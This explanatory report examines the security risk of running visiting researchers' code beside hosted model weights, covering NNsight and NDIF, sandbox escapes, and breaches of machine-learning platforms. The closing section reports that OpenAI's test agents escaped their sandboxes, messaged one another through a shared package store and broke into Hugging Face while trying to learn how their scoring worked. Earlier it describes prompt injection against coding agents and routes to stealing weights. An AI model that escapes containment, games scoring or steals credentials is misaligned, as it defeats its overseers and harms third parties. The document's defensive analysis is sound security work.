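# Visiting researchers' code near hosted model weights: the security risk and the alternatives

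## Hosted weights, visiting researchers and the boundary between them

In hosted research access, an organisation (the host) keeps an AI model on its own computers and lets outside researchers (the visitors) run experiments there on the model's inner workings. The host's main concern is the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model freely, retrain it to remove its safeguards, or pass it on.

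The general idea is called structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and explains that an interface to a distant computer lets someone use the tool without receiving the file. In one of Shevlane's examples, a developer lets academics run interpretability tests (studies of how a model arrives at its outputs) on an otherwise private model. A host can later close a researcher's account, but a developer that sends out copies of the weights cannot recall them. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank,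 recounts the case.

### How a hosted experiment runs

Before any visitor arrives, the host loads the weights into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the model's arithmetic. A large model fills many GPUs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 530 billion weights, which take up about a terabyte at two bytes each, so the host has to spread them over several machines. The visitor writes an experiment and sends it to the host as a request. A front-end server passes it to the machines that hold the model, each machine runs the computation for its own slice of the weights, and one of them gathers the results. The visitor's computer then fetches whatever the experiment marked for saving.

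Requests take that route on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service for models whose weights are already public, and a host of a closed model would need something much like it. Every machine receives the whole request, so any arbitrary code in a request would run beside every slice of the weights.

What visitors mostly want to see are activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes one particular input. The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, while the activations are new each time. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a running vector of numbers called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: every layer reads from the vector and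 adds its own result back in. Slightly simplified,

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}^{l} + \text{feedforward}^{l}$$

where $x^{l}$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, the attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward term works on each token separately. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Researchers access these numbers with a hook, a piece of code that sits at some point in the model and reads or changes the activations as they pass. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a short example for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Their hook sits in the feed-forward part of a single layer. When the model runs on the prompt "The truth is the", the hook sets three neurons (three entries in that layer's activations) to 10 at the last token. The model then produces a word with the opposite meaning,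 for instance "lie" instead of "truth". The hook doesn't change the weights, so running the prompt again without it gives the ordinary answer.

In PyTorch, the usual Python library for neural networks, this takes six lines, and the security problem is visible in the first. PyTorch passes the hook function both the activations and the module, which is the part of the model that the hook is attached to. The module contains its own weights. One more line of code would save them to a file, and a loop over the layers would save the rest of the model. Anthropic's internal research tool Garçon also let researchers attach hooks by running arbitrary code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that users therefore could not safely share one loaded model, so each had to have a separate one.

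Much of the research that visitors would bring relies on five methods, all of which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, survey:

- Probing trains a small classifier on activations to detect some property, such as whether the model is being deceptive.
- Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations during a run, to push the model's behaviour in a particular direction.
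- Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the answer follows, for example whether it restores "Seattle" after the researcher has scrambled the words "Space Needle" in the prompt.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on very many activations, that splits them into a much larger set of features, few of them active at once and each easier to interpret than a raw neuron.
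- Gradient attribution calculates how sensitive an output is to small changes in each input or internal component, and so which of them mattered most.

Each of these requires some operation to run where the weights are, but the visitor does not need to hold the weights. The main security question is who gets to write that operation.

### Who might misuse a visitor's access

Hosted weights are at risk from careless visitors as well as from the more obvious threat, a visitor who passes the host's vetting and intends to steal them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rate such threats from 1 to 5 on two scales, one for the attacker's resources and one for how far the threat depends on deliberate intent. A disgruntled contractor gets 1 for resources and 5 for intent, while a state espionage programme gets 5 on both. Many of their scenarios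 need little or no ill will from the researcher, such as an evaluator leaving login details in an unsecured repository.

Attackers usually get in through stolen accounts. In August 2025 Google reported that thieves had taken access tokens (digital passes that stand in for a password) from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of customer data and then, according to the chatbot's maker, searched the data for more credentials. Hurel and colleagues cite the case because Drift was a trusted third party, as a visiting researcher is.

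A careless visitor can do the same damage by installing the wrong software. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (18 November 2026) described two poisoned releases of a Microsoft package on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the package. It searched for secrets in the user's credential files and in the settings of other processes on the same machine. The releases came from the legitimate publisher's account, so a visitor who checked the package's name and origin would have found nothing wrong. A month earlier, Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, analysed credential theft by the same startup method in LiteLLM, a library for calling language models.

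A malicious package on a visitor's laptop gives an attacker the visitor's account. If the visitor's experiment includes the package, the attacker's code runs on the host, next to the weights, without needing an account.

More can go wrong if an AI coding agent writes the visitor's experiments. The agent may choose packages that the visitor never looks at. It may also obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads. In 2025 security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data, and a coding agent that browses documentation is exposed to the same kind of attack. The agent may also do something that neither the visitor nor any attacker wanted, which Hurel and colleagues call model misbehaviour and mostly set aside. An honest visitor may therefore submit harmful code, and the host can't easily distinguish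 these cases from a malicious visitor because the code always arrives under a valid login. Background checks help against malicious visitors but do little about the other cases.

The harm can also take different forms. Theft of the weights is permanent. Tampering means changing the model or the software around it, so that later users unknowingly work with an altered model. A host that notices can reload a clean copy, but any results from the meantime are suspect. Spying means reading another visitor's prompts, activations or findings, which may include unpublished ways around the model's safeguards. Giving each visitor a separate copy of the model on separate machines would stop most spying and keep one visitor's tampering from affecting the others, but it wouldn't prevent theft, since every copy is complete.

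### Why the number of accounts matters

Suppose each account has a 1% chance per year of compromise by one of these routes. The figure is only an illustration. If $p$ is that chance and the $n$ accounts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 10 accounts this comes to about 10%. It passes 50% at 69 accounts and reaches about 95% at 300. To keep the risk with 300 visitors as low as with 10, a host would have to reduce the yearly chance per account to roughly one in 3,000, which would be hard to achieve with university laptops.

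Treating the accounts as independent is only an approximation, because one attack on shared software can compromise many of them at once. The LiteLLM attackers used stolen tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub to push and approve malicious packages, which put everyone who installed that version at risk, according to Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*. Visitors to the same host probably use many of the same packages, so their compromises would tend to cluster. In the extreme case, where all 300 accounts are compromised together or not at all, the chance of any compromise in a year drops to 1%, but any compromise would affect all 300. Clustering therefore makes 95% an overestimate, provided the 1% annual risk per account is right. That 1% may well be too low, because an attacker who wants one particular model can search through 300 people for the one with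 the worst security habits.

An attacker who compromises an account still has to get the weights out. Where visitors may run any code they like beside the weights, that second step could be close to certain to succeed. If better isolation (the barriers that stop one program from reading or altering what belongs to another) cut its chance of success to 1%, the yearly risk of theft from 300 accounts would fall from about 95% to about 3%. The independence assumption is weakest here, because an attacker could exploit the same hole in the host's isolation from any account. Still, the host has far more control over its own barriers than over the habits of 300 visitors.

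### Levels of access and how experts rate them

Visitors get widely varying levels of access, and the terms for those levels are recent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't spell out what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels to fill the gap. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, some of its activations, and the option of further training on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets evaluators view and change activations, gradients and the scores behind each output, and train the model towards an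 objective of their choosing. Documentation also increases with each level, from minimal to comprehensive.

Most of the five research methods need at least grey-box access, and those that change activations or use gradients need white-box access. But white-box access in this sense does not have to include a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Tlaie and Farrell call a version of this "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run arbitrary processes on the model indirectly, without copying it. It is hard, and may not be possible, for a host to allow arbitrary processes and still guarantee that the model can't be copied.

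Hurel and colleagues took over the three levels and built an Access–Risk Matrix on them, which sets types of access against types of security risk. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that the access makes the attack meaningfully easier. For model internals and for the computers that run the model, their main ratings are:

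| Type of access | Model theft | Model manipulation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading internals | High | No rating | High | Medium | No rating |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Compute infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |

These ratings are expert judgements based on three online workshops in late 2025 and consultations with individual experts, involving 39 people in all, as well as published research and reported incidents. The report calls them "merely indicative rather than conclusive". Google supported the project and is also one of the companies that would have to grant such access, although the report states that its views are not necessarily Google's.

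The matrix also fits hosted research imperfectly. "Reading internals" covers reading both activations and weights, and its theft rating is high because weights can be copied directly, so the rating overstates the danger from a host that shows visitors only activations. No row describes a visitor's own program running beside the weights, which combines access to internals with access to the machines. No column covers one visitor spying on another, though Tlaie and Farrell do list a similar risk, a misconfigured testing environment that leaks one team's evaluation data to others.

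### Alternatives to running visitors' code freely

Hosts have four main ways to let research go ahead without giving every visitor free rein beside the weights, and they can combine them.

- A fixed query interface offers a set list of operations, such as "return the activations at this layer", and the host's own code carries them out.
- Sandboxed execution runs the visitor's code in a restricted environment with no access to the rest of the system, in some designs inside an enclave, a hardware-protected area whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read.
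- Code review has a person or an automated check approve the visitor's program before it runs on the real model.
- Output limits restrict how much data, and what kind, may leave the host's facility, so that an intruder who reaches the weights still has trouble getting a terabyte of them out.

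## The National Deep Inference Fabric: many users' experiments inside one running model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US academic service that keeps large open-weight models running so that researchers elsewhere can experiment on their internals. The National Science Foundation funds it, a team based at Northeastern University builds it, and most of the computing power comes from DeltaAI, a supercomputer in Illinois. In 2024 the team offered early access to US-affiliated academic users who completed a short application. Users write their experiments with NNsight, the team's free Python library, which also works with models running on their own computers.

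Few academics can run the largest models, even when the weights are free to download. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, puts the practical limit for most of them at about 100 billion weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how far research had fallen behind by recording the largest model in each of 184 papers. They drew these from the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability, leaving out papers without model experiments, papers from before 2019, and papers that studied only closed, custom or non-transformer models. In 2019 and 2020 the median open model on release was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

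These counts don't show why researchers chose small models, and all 184 papers come from one survey's citations. Some researchers would have chosen small models even if large ones were affordable, because small models are quicker to rerun and easier to take apart. Still, cost must be a large part of the reason. A model with 530 billion weights needs at least 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load. Ten researchers with their own copies would need 140 GPUs, most of which would sit idle while the researchers think about their results.

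Anthropic accepted this kind of cost with Garçon, which ran separate copies of a model and allowed any code in its hooks. Garçon's users were colleagues, so the separate copies were presumably more useful for keeping one person's bug from spoiling another's experiment than for preventing theft.

Petals, a network in which volunteers' computers each hold part of a model, avoids the problem by keeping researchers' own calculations on their own computers. Activations travel back and forth over the internet, which makes Petals slow for work on model internals. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found NDIF much faster for experiments that change activations. A host of closed weights could also leave researchers' calculations on their own computers and run no visitor's code, but it would have to export activations in bulk.

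NDIF brings the experiment to the model. Its original design made this tolerable by tightly limiting what an experiment could contain.

### Three neurons, from Python to answer

In the three-neuron experiment that makes Llama 3.1 8B answer "lie" instead of "truth", the researcher first writes Python code to select the last matrix in the feed-forward part of layer 16 and three of the neurons that feed into it (numbers 394, 5490 and 8929). The researcher then opens a block of code with a "trace" command and the prompt. Inside the block, one instruction sets the three neurons to 10 and another saves the model's output.

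In the 2024 versions of NNsight, none of these instructions took effect when Python reached them. The library gave the code placeholders instead of real activations and recorded each operation on a placeholder as a node in an "intervention graph". By the end of the block, the graph for this experiment had five nodes:

1. Get the input of the chosen matrix.
2. Select the three neurons.
3. Set them to 10.
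4. Get the model's final output.
5. Save it for the researcher.

The paper calls the nodes that read from the model "getters" and those that write to it "setters". The nodes in between do arithmetic on tensors, which are grids of numbers. NNsight wrapped 217 PyTorch operations for this arithmetic.

The researcher's computer then writes the graph as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and sends it to NDIF. JSON can hold names, numbers and lists, but nothing in it runs by itself. The server has to match each operation's name to code it already has.

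On the server, NNsight attaches hooks at the two places that the graph mentions. The model runs as usual until it reaches the first hook. The server then carries out the part of the graph that depends on the activations there, and the model continues with the altered values. If the activations are split across several GPUs, NDIF first gathers them into one complete tensor and splits it again afterwards. The server deletes each intermediate value as soon as no later node uses it, unless the researcher has marked it for saving. At the end, the server removes the hooks.

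Three neurons are enough to change the answer because each has its own column of weights in the matrix that follows. Setting them to 10 changes what the layer adds to the residual stream by

$$\Delta = \sum_{n} (10 - a_n)\, w_n$$

where the sum runs over the three neurons, $a_n$ is a neuron's ordinary activation and $w_n$ is its column of weights. The later layers all work from the altered stream.

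The server returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary at every position in the prompt. The researcher's own computer then finds that the highest score at the last position belongs to "lie". The researcher could have put that step inside the block instead, and the server would have returned a single number. Much interpretability research similarly uses a great deal of the model's internal data to calculate a small result.

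### What "safe co-tenancy" covers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the result safe co-tenancy, meaning that many users can share one loaded model without endangering each other. In the version they describe, users take turns. They also planned to run several users' prompts in a single batch, with each graph confined to its own rows. That would use the GPUs more efficiently, but it would put users' activations in the same tensors, where a slicing mistake could expose one user's data to another.

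The graph is safer than free-form hooks. A visitor can't open a file or a network connection as long as the server's list of operations includes neither. A poisoned software package on the visitor's laptop could still steal their NDIF key or quietly change the graph, but it couldn't reach the server inside a list of tensor operations.

Users who work with the model's parameters (its weights) get a copy, so their changes don't affect the next user. This protects the weights from tampering but doesn't keep them secret. The project's own page lists access to "model parameters" among NNsight's key features, next to activations and gradients. That access is useful and harmless with Llama, because anyone can already download its weights, but with a closed model it would let a visitor steal the weights through an ordinary request.

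Training complicates the obvious remedy of taking parameter access off the list, because it makes it hard to say which tensors a visitor may download. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher trains a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices added to one layer, on Llama 3.1 70B. The code creates the matrices on the server and goes through 100 training examples in batches of 10, adjusting the matrices after each batch to make the model more likely to answer a blank prompt with "Paris". The server then sends the trained matrices back to the researcher.

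Those matrices are new weights, and the researcher is entitled to them. A server that returned no weights would block this kind of research, but one that returned only the visitor's own would have to track where every tensor came from. Otherwise, a visitor could add some of the model's weights to an adapter, download the sum and subtract the adapter at home. Strict tracking soon becomes unworkable too, because every activation is computed from the model's weights, and a visitor can sometimes compute weights from activations alone. The host of a closed model would therefore have to check what the listed operations can do in combination as well as separately. With 217 operations plus loops and training, that is a big job, though much smaller than checking all of Python.

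### From a list of operations to ordinary Python

NNsight no longer uses the list. Since version 0.5, which was in use by September 2025 according to NNsight's *Releases* (2026), the library has run the researcher's own code. According to NNsight's guide for AI coding agents, when Python reaches a trace block, the library skips it, extracts the code inside and compiles it as a function. The function runs in a worker thread, a second line of execution within the same program as the model. When the function needs a layer's output, it pauses until the model has computed it, receives the real tensor, and runs its code before letting the model continue.

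This is much more convenient for researchers, who can write an ordinary "if" statement that depends on the activations, print a value to see what went wrong, or use familiar functions without waiting for someone to add them to a list. The NNsight package page for version 0.8.4 (November 2026) invites users to "write ordinary Python against any internal value".

Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) rewrote how users' code is sent to the server in January, shortly before version 0.6. Earlier releases sent bytecode, or compiled Python, which can fail if the user and the server have different versions of Python. The new version sends source code, packed with cloudpickle, which turns Python functions and objects into bytes. A function called "register" lets users include their own modules, which would otherwise be missing on the server. Greptile, an automated code reviewer, reported no security issues in the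 change, but it reviewed only the library, and the harder security questions concern the server that runs the code.

One risk arises before the experiment starts. Cloudpickle builds on pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects, and loading a pickle can execute code, which attackers have exploited in breaches of machine-learning platforms. If a server unpacks a request before inspecting it, the inspection may come too late.

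NDIF returns saved values as a download, and it also sends back anything the code prints as a log message while the job runs. The guide recommends printing to check the shape or average of an activation. If a host limited downloads but not the log, a patient user could still copy data out through the log, though more slowly.

The guide's account of remote execution covers keys, queues, printing and saving, but doesn't list blocked operations or packages. The NDIF server's README explains how to install, start and test the server, and doesn't mention restrictions on users' code either. The server may well have some, but a company considering hosting closed weights this way would have to audit the server itself to find out how much of Python a visitor can use.

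Developers who follow the README run the service in Docker containers, which separate a program from the rest of the machine. A container can keep a visitor's code away from other services and their passwords, but not from weights in the same container. If the server works as the guide describes, the separation is even weaker, because threads in one program share all of its memory.

AI agents may write much of this code, which brings added risks. The January 2026 release added a guide of about 1,800 lines for agents, and the package page now offers add-ons that teach the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI Codex to use NNsight.

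### Why restricting Python from within Python is hard

A host that hopes to keep the convenience of Python and forbid only the dangerous parts might use RestrictedPython, a well-known tool. The Software Sustainability Institute, a British organisation that supports research software, points out that RestrictedPython defines a permitted subset of the language and does not create a sandbox. The tool rewrites a program so that a guard function checks each request for an attribute (a value or function attached to an object) before the lookup happens.

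The guards are necessary because every Python object has attributes that lead to other objects. A piece of text has an attribute that points to its class, the class points to the more general class it comes from, and from there a program can find nearly every other class in memory. In a large program, at least one of them can usually open a file or run a command. A visitor who finds a path of attributes to the file functions can use them without being given permission.

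A guard checks the lookups in the visitor's code, but not those inside the trusted library functions it calls. The developers of django-moo, a server for text-based games whose players can write small Python programs, ran into this problem with a seemingly harmless module for handling text. django-moo's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference* explains that the module's formatting function accepts a description of an attribute and looks it up with Python's ordinary, unguarded method. A player could therefore use it to get an object's class, which the guard would have blocked, and from there reach the whole database. The developers removed the module from the permitted list.

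The same function has caused trouble for years in Jinja, a widely used Python tool for filling in templates such as web pages. NVIDIA's documentation lists four escapes from Jinja's sandbox, with catalogue numbers from 2016, 2019, 2024 and 2025, all of which used Python's text-formatting methods. Each time the developers closed one route, somebody found another. NVIDIA's answer is to give remote templates plain data, such as names and lists, rather than Python objects. NNsight's original graph followed much the same principle.

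A host can't easily restrict interpretability researchers to plain data. Most experiments need PyTorch, which has thousands of functions, including some that read and write files. Even activations are risky to hand over, because when PyTorch is tracking gradients, each activation carries a record of the calculation that produced it, and that record refers back to the weights. Gradient attribution depends on this record, so a host would have to keep it working and find a way to stop visitors from following it to the weights.

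Honest mistakes can also harm other users. The Software Sustainability Institute mentions endless loops, runaway memory use and junk files that fill the disk. In NNsight, code that tries to access layer 5 and then layer 2 can wait forever, because the model has already passed layer 2. If users take turns on one model, everyone in the queue waits too, unless the server enforces a time limit.

Language-level rules are still worth having because they catch many accidents and slow down an attacker, but the secrecy of closed weights should not depend on them. Protecting the weights requires a barrier outside Python, such as a separate process that receives copies of activations and cannot access the model's memory. Copying takes time, and experiments that need gradients to flow through the model become more awkward.

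### From open weights to closed ones

Nobody needs to break into NDIF to get Llama's weights, so the remaining risks are tampering, spying on other users and misuse of the machines. The team could reasonably accept more of these risks in exchange for better research tools. In the first version of their paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that NNsight cannot run closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, but that companies could support the same interface without giving up custody of their weights.

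Bau, a co-author of the paper, goes further and imagines a network of hosts, some of them equipped for closed models. The safeguards would include contracts that forbid extracting the weights, neutral hosts that don't compete with the model's developer, and limits on outgoing data. He presents the publicly funded service as a pilot whose standards could later support safety audits of commercial models.

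He was writing in July 2024, when an experiment reached the server as a graph. Contracts and neutral hosts are as useful now as they were then, although neither helps much against someone using a stolen account. Technical safeguards now have to cover more, because a visitor's Python can try to interfere with any check that runs in the same program. A host that adopted today's NNsight for a closed model would need to enforce its limits from somewhere the visitor's code can't reach. It could also go back to accepting graphs and remove every operation that returns parameters. Researchers would lose some of the freedom the newer versions gave them, but the three-neuron experiment would still run.

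## Machine-learning platforms breached through customers' code

Commercial AI platforms already face the problem that an organization hosting closed weights would have. They run customers' models, training jobs and applications on shared machines, and rely on barriers outside each customer's program to keep it away from everyone else's data. Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers got past such barriers at Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP and Google, usually with only an ordinary customer account. They reported the flaws to the companies privately first, so nearly all were fixed before they became public.

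### Model files that can run code

Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models, and it will also run an uploaded model on its own machines so that others can try it. In April 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, described uploading a copy of GPT-2, a small and old language model, that they had altered to run their own commands when Hugging Face loaded it. The altered model still gave normal answers to normal questions. This first step didn't require a bug, because the file was in Python's pickle format, which allows a file to run code when it is loaded.

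A model saved as a pickle file is stored as a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Python has no built-in way to rebuild every kind of object a library might define, so the format lets the file name a function and its inputs, and the loader calls that function. Ordinary model files depend on this, since restoring a PyTorch tensor means calling one of PyTorch's functions. A malicious file instead names a function that runs commands on the machine. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) explains that the call happens during loading, before the program has a finished object to check.

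Hugging Face was already scanning uploads for suspicious pickles and labelling the ones it found, but it still ran them because so many people used the format. In its reply to Wiz, Hugging Face said that it had fixed all the problems in the report and explained why it would not ban pickle for the time being. It chose to keep scanning and warning, to strengthen the isolation of the areas where models run, and to promote safetensors, a format that holds only the numbers and their labels. Rapid7, another security company, describes criminals who used pickled model files on Hugging Face to spread programs that give them remote control of a victim's computer.

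A research host could require safetensors for any numbers that visitors upload, such as steering vectors, probes and sparse autoencoders, and this would hardly hinder the research. The requirement would help much less with the experiments themselves. NNsight packs its users' code with a relative of pickle, but even a perfectly safe file format would make little difference, because the host then runs that code.

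### What the container left within reach

The Wiz researchers' code ran at Hugging Face in a container, one of many that Kubernetes, a widely used management program, was running across a cluster of machines. Without breaking out of the container, they could obtain the credentials of the machine it ran on and use them to read passwords and keys stored in the cluster. Wiz concluded that an attacker could then have reached other customers' private models. It called the setting that allowed this a common insecure default, and recommended blocking containers from the service that issues the machine's credentials.

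Wiz's researchers also tested Spaces, the part of Hugging Face that hosts customers' applications. Running applications were well isolated, but the platform built them from customers' instructions in a separate environment with weaker barriers. Code run during a build could read or overwrite every software image in an internal store shared by many customers. By overwriting an image, an attacker could have put code into another customer's application. Wiz advised requiring a login even for internal stores. A host that installs packages for visiting researchers also has a build step, and could easily neglect it by focusing only on securing the experiment that follows.

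Replicate, which runs customers' models for them, accepted containers holding the customer's own code. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* (May 2024) describes an attack from inside one such container. The researchers could not easily break out of it, and it held no credentials for the cluster, but it shared its network with a second container. That container had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue that carried many customers' requests and results. The researchers had no password for the queue, but they could send commands through this connection because it was already logged in. They tested this on a request from another account of their own, and could read both the prompt and the model's answer and change the answer before it arrived. Replicate promptly fixed the problem with "new mitigations" that Wiz does not describe.

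A year later, the same research team reached the queue again. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson, 2025) describes a newly discovered flaw that let a program escape from its container at Replicate and read the files of the machine outside, which led to the queue's password. Flaws in the software that connects containers to GPUs can also allow such an escape. Customers' prompts and results were within reach in both years because they all passed through one queue, even though the container had more or less held in 2024. At a research host, a shared queue would put every visitor's experiments and results at the same risk.

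SAP, the German business software company, let customers of its AI Core service run training jobs with any code they liked. A filter beside each job blocked nearly all traffic to SAP's internal systems, and automatic checks refused jobs that asked for administrator rights. Wiz's *SAPwned* (July 2024) reports that the checks missed two less obvious settings, which together let a job run under the filter's own identity, which the filter did not restrict.

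Several internal services behind the filter were open to anyone who could reach them. Six shared file stores needed no password and held customers' code and training data, sorted by customer. A service for installing software, also without a password, gave the researchers administrator rights over the whole cluster. They could then reach other customers' models and the keys that customers had given SAP for their accounts with Amazon and other cloud companies. In Wiz's view, better protection of the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

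The researchers reported the flaws on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first one and replaced the relevant secrets on 16 February. Twelve days later the researchers got around the patch using two new flaws. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May, 111 days after the first report. Wiz says that no customer data was compromised, but anyone else who had found the same route would have had more than three months to use it after SAP received the report.

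### Accounts that could read too much

Programs on Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models, run under service accounts, which are identities they use to log in to other Google services. Several of these accounts had far more access than the programs needed, so the researchers did not have to escape from a container or get past a network filter. *ModeLeak* (November 2024), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two examples.

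The first was a custom job, which is the customer's own code for tuning a model. The job's account could read all of the customer project's file storage and database tables. Someone with permission only to create jobs could therefore read data that the project's owner had never meant them to see.

The second was a deployed model that the researchers had altered to run their code. Its account had read-only permissions but could read every other model deployed in the project, including other teams' models. It could also copy the adapter weights of fine-tuned language models, even though Google had disabled the export button for those models. Google has fixed both flaws.

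All of this took place inside a single customer's project, so it did not let one customer read another's models. That separation does little to protect a research host, whose visitors might all be working inside the host's own project. Read-only access, a cautious choice for many systems, does not protect weights from theft, because a thief only needs to read them.

In March 2026 Hadad, who also works at Unit 42, reported a way into Vertex AI from outside the customer's project. When a customer uploaded a model, Google's Python library could put it in someone else's temporary storage, because the library checked that the storage existed but not who owned it. The owner could then replace the model with a pickle file that ran code. In Hadad's tests, this code gained access to a service account with the same name as the one in *ModeLeak*, which could read other deployments, including a complete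 model with its trained weights.

Google made the storage names unpredictable on 31 March and added an ownership check on 15 April, 41 days after the report. The repairs close the way in but do not reduce what the account can read. Google had also fixed the flaws that Unit 42 reported in *ModeLeak*, but a new way in again led to other people's models.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks. The agents' default account could read all the files in the customer's storage and download private software images belonging to Google. Google responded by documenting these accounts more clearly and advising customers to supply their own account with narrower permissions. It also confirmed that the default account could not alter the images Google uses in production. Customers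 still have to set up the narrower account themselves, and many will presumably keep the default.

A research host could avoid much of this by loading the weights under an account that only its own software can use, then starting the visitor's code with no account. If the visitor's code shares memory with the model, as it does in current versions of NNsight, the loaded copy would still be exposed. But the visitor couldn't fetch another copy from storage, or any other models kept there.

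### A break-in that was not a test

Security researchers found all of these platform flaws, mostly by attacking their own projects and accounts. Their reports show what a thief could have taken, but not how often models are actually stolen. A company that lost a model to a careful thief might never find out. Nobody knows how many platforms would have resisted these attacks either, since researchers rarely publish failed attacks. Wiz and Palo Alto Networks sell products meant to prevent these problems, which gives them a reason to pick alarming examples, although the companies they tested accepted the findings.

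In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity exercises in sandboxes that were meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a package store that all the sandboxes shared. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get onto the internet. Artifactory's maker has since fixed the flaw.

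The agents also used Artifactory to leave messages for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted about 1,200 agents that communicated this way, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible by mistake, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas the July press reports had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers.

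The agents that breached Hugging Face got in through an uploaded dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the breach to two features of the system that processes datasets. One could run a loading program supplied with the dataset, and the other could be made to treat text in a settings file as instructions, a weakness related to the problem with Jinja templates. The agents' code took over the processing machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The Wiz researchers had done something similar in 2024 with a model file. After their report, Hugging Face strengthened the areas where models run, but the agents entered through the system that processes datasets.

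*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some code repositories among the things the intruders reached. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it ships to users. It closed both routes by which datasets could run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened its rules on what its clusters may run. It also changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

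A research host would probably want a package store like OpenAI's, because it lets visitors install software without giving their experiments internet access. But every visitor's sandbox would then be connected to the same complicated program. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, Artifactory was never designed to keep its users from communicating with one another, so creating the message board may not have required exploiting a flaw. A safer store would give each visitor a separate, read-only selection of packages, though this would slow down anyone who needs an unusual library.

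Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, so a visitor's coding agent that gets stuck on an experiment could plausibly do similar harm without anyone intending it.

### When unknown flaws become cheap to find

All of these platforms had flaws their owners didn't know about, and a research host will have some too. The evidence from 2026 makes it hard to keep assuming that finding such flaws takes rare skills and a lot of time. Hosts have usually been able to assume this, and so to expect that most flaws would stay hidden until somebody friendly reported them.

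Hadad found the Vertex AI flaw with the help of a language model that searched Google's code for particular patterns, and writes that analysis that once took days is now much faster. OpenAI's agents got through Artifactory although nobody had asked them to look for flaws in it. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, then worked with OpenAI on fixes. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a single new version list eight separate flaws credited to OpenAI. Hugging Face judges that AI reduces the resources needed to run a broad, prolonged attack with many stages.

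None of this shows how much it costs to find a flaw. Hadad still had to direct the language model. The July agents used a leading laboratory's computing power, and some ran on an internal model that the public can't use, so an ordinary thief could not have repeated the attack at the time. That advantage may not last long, because capable models tend to become cheaper and more widely available.

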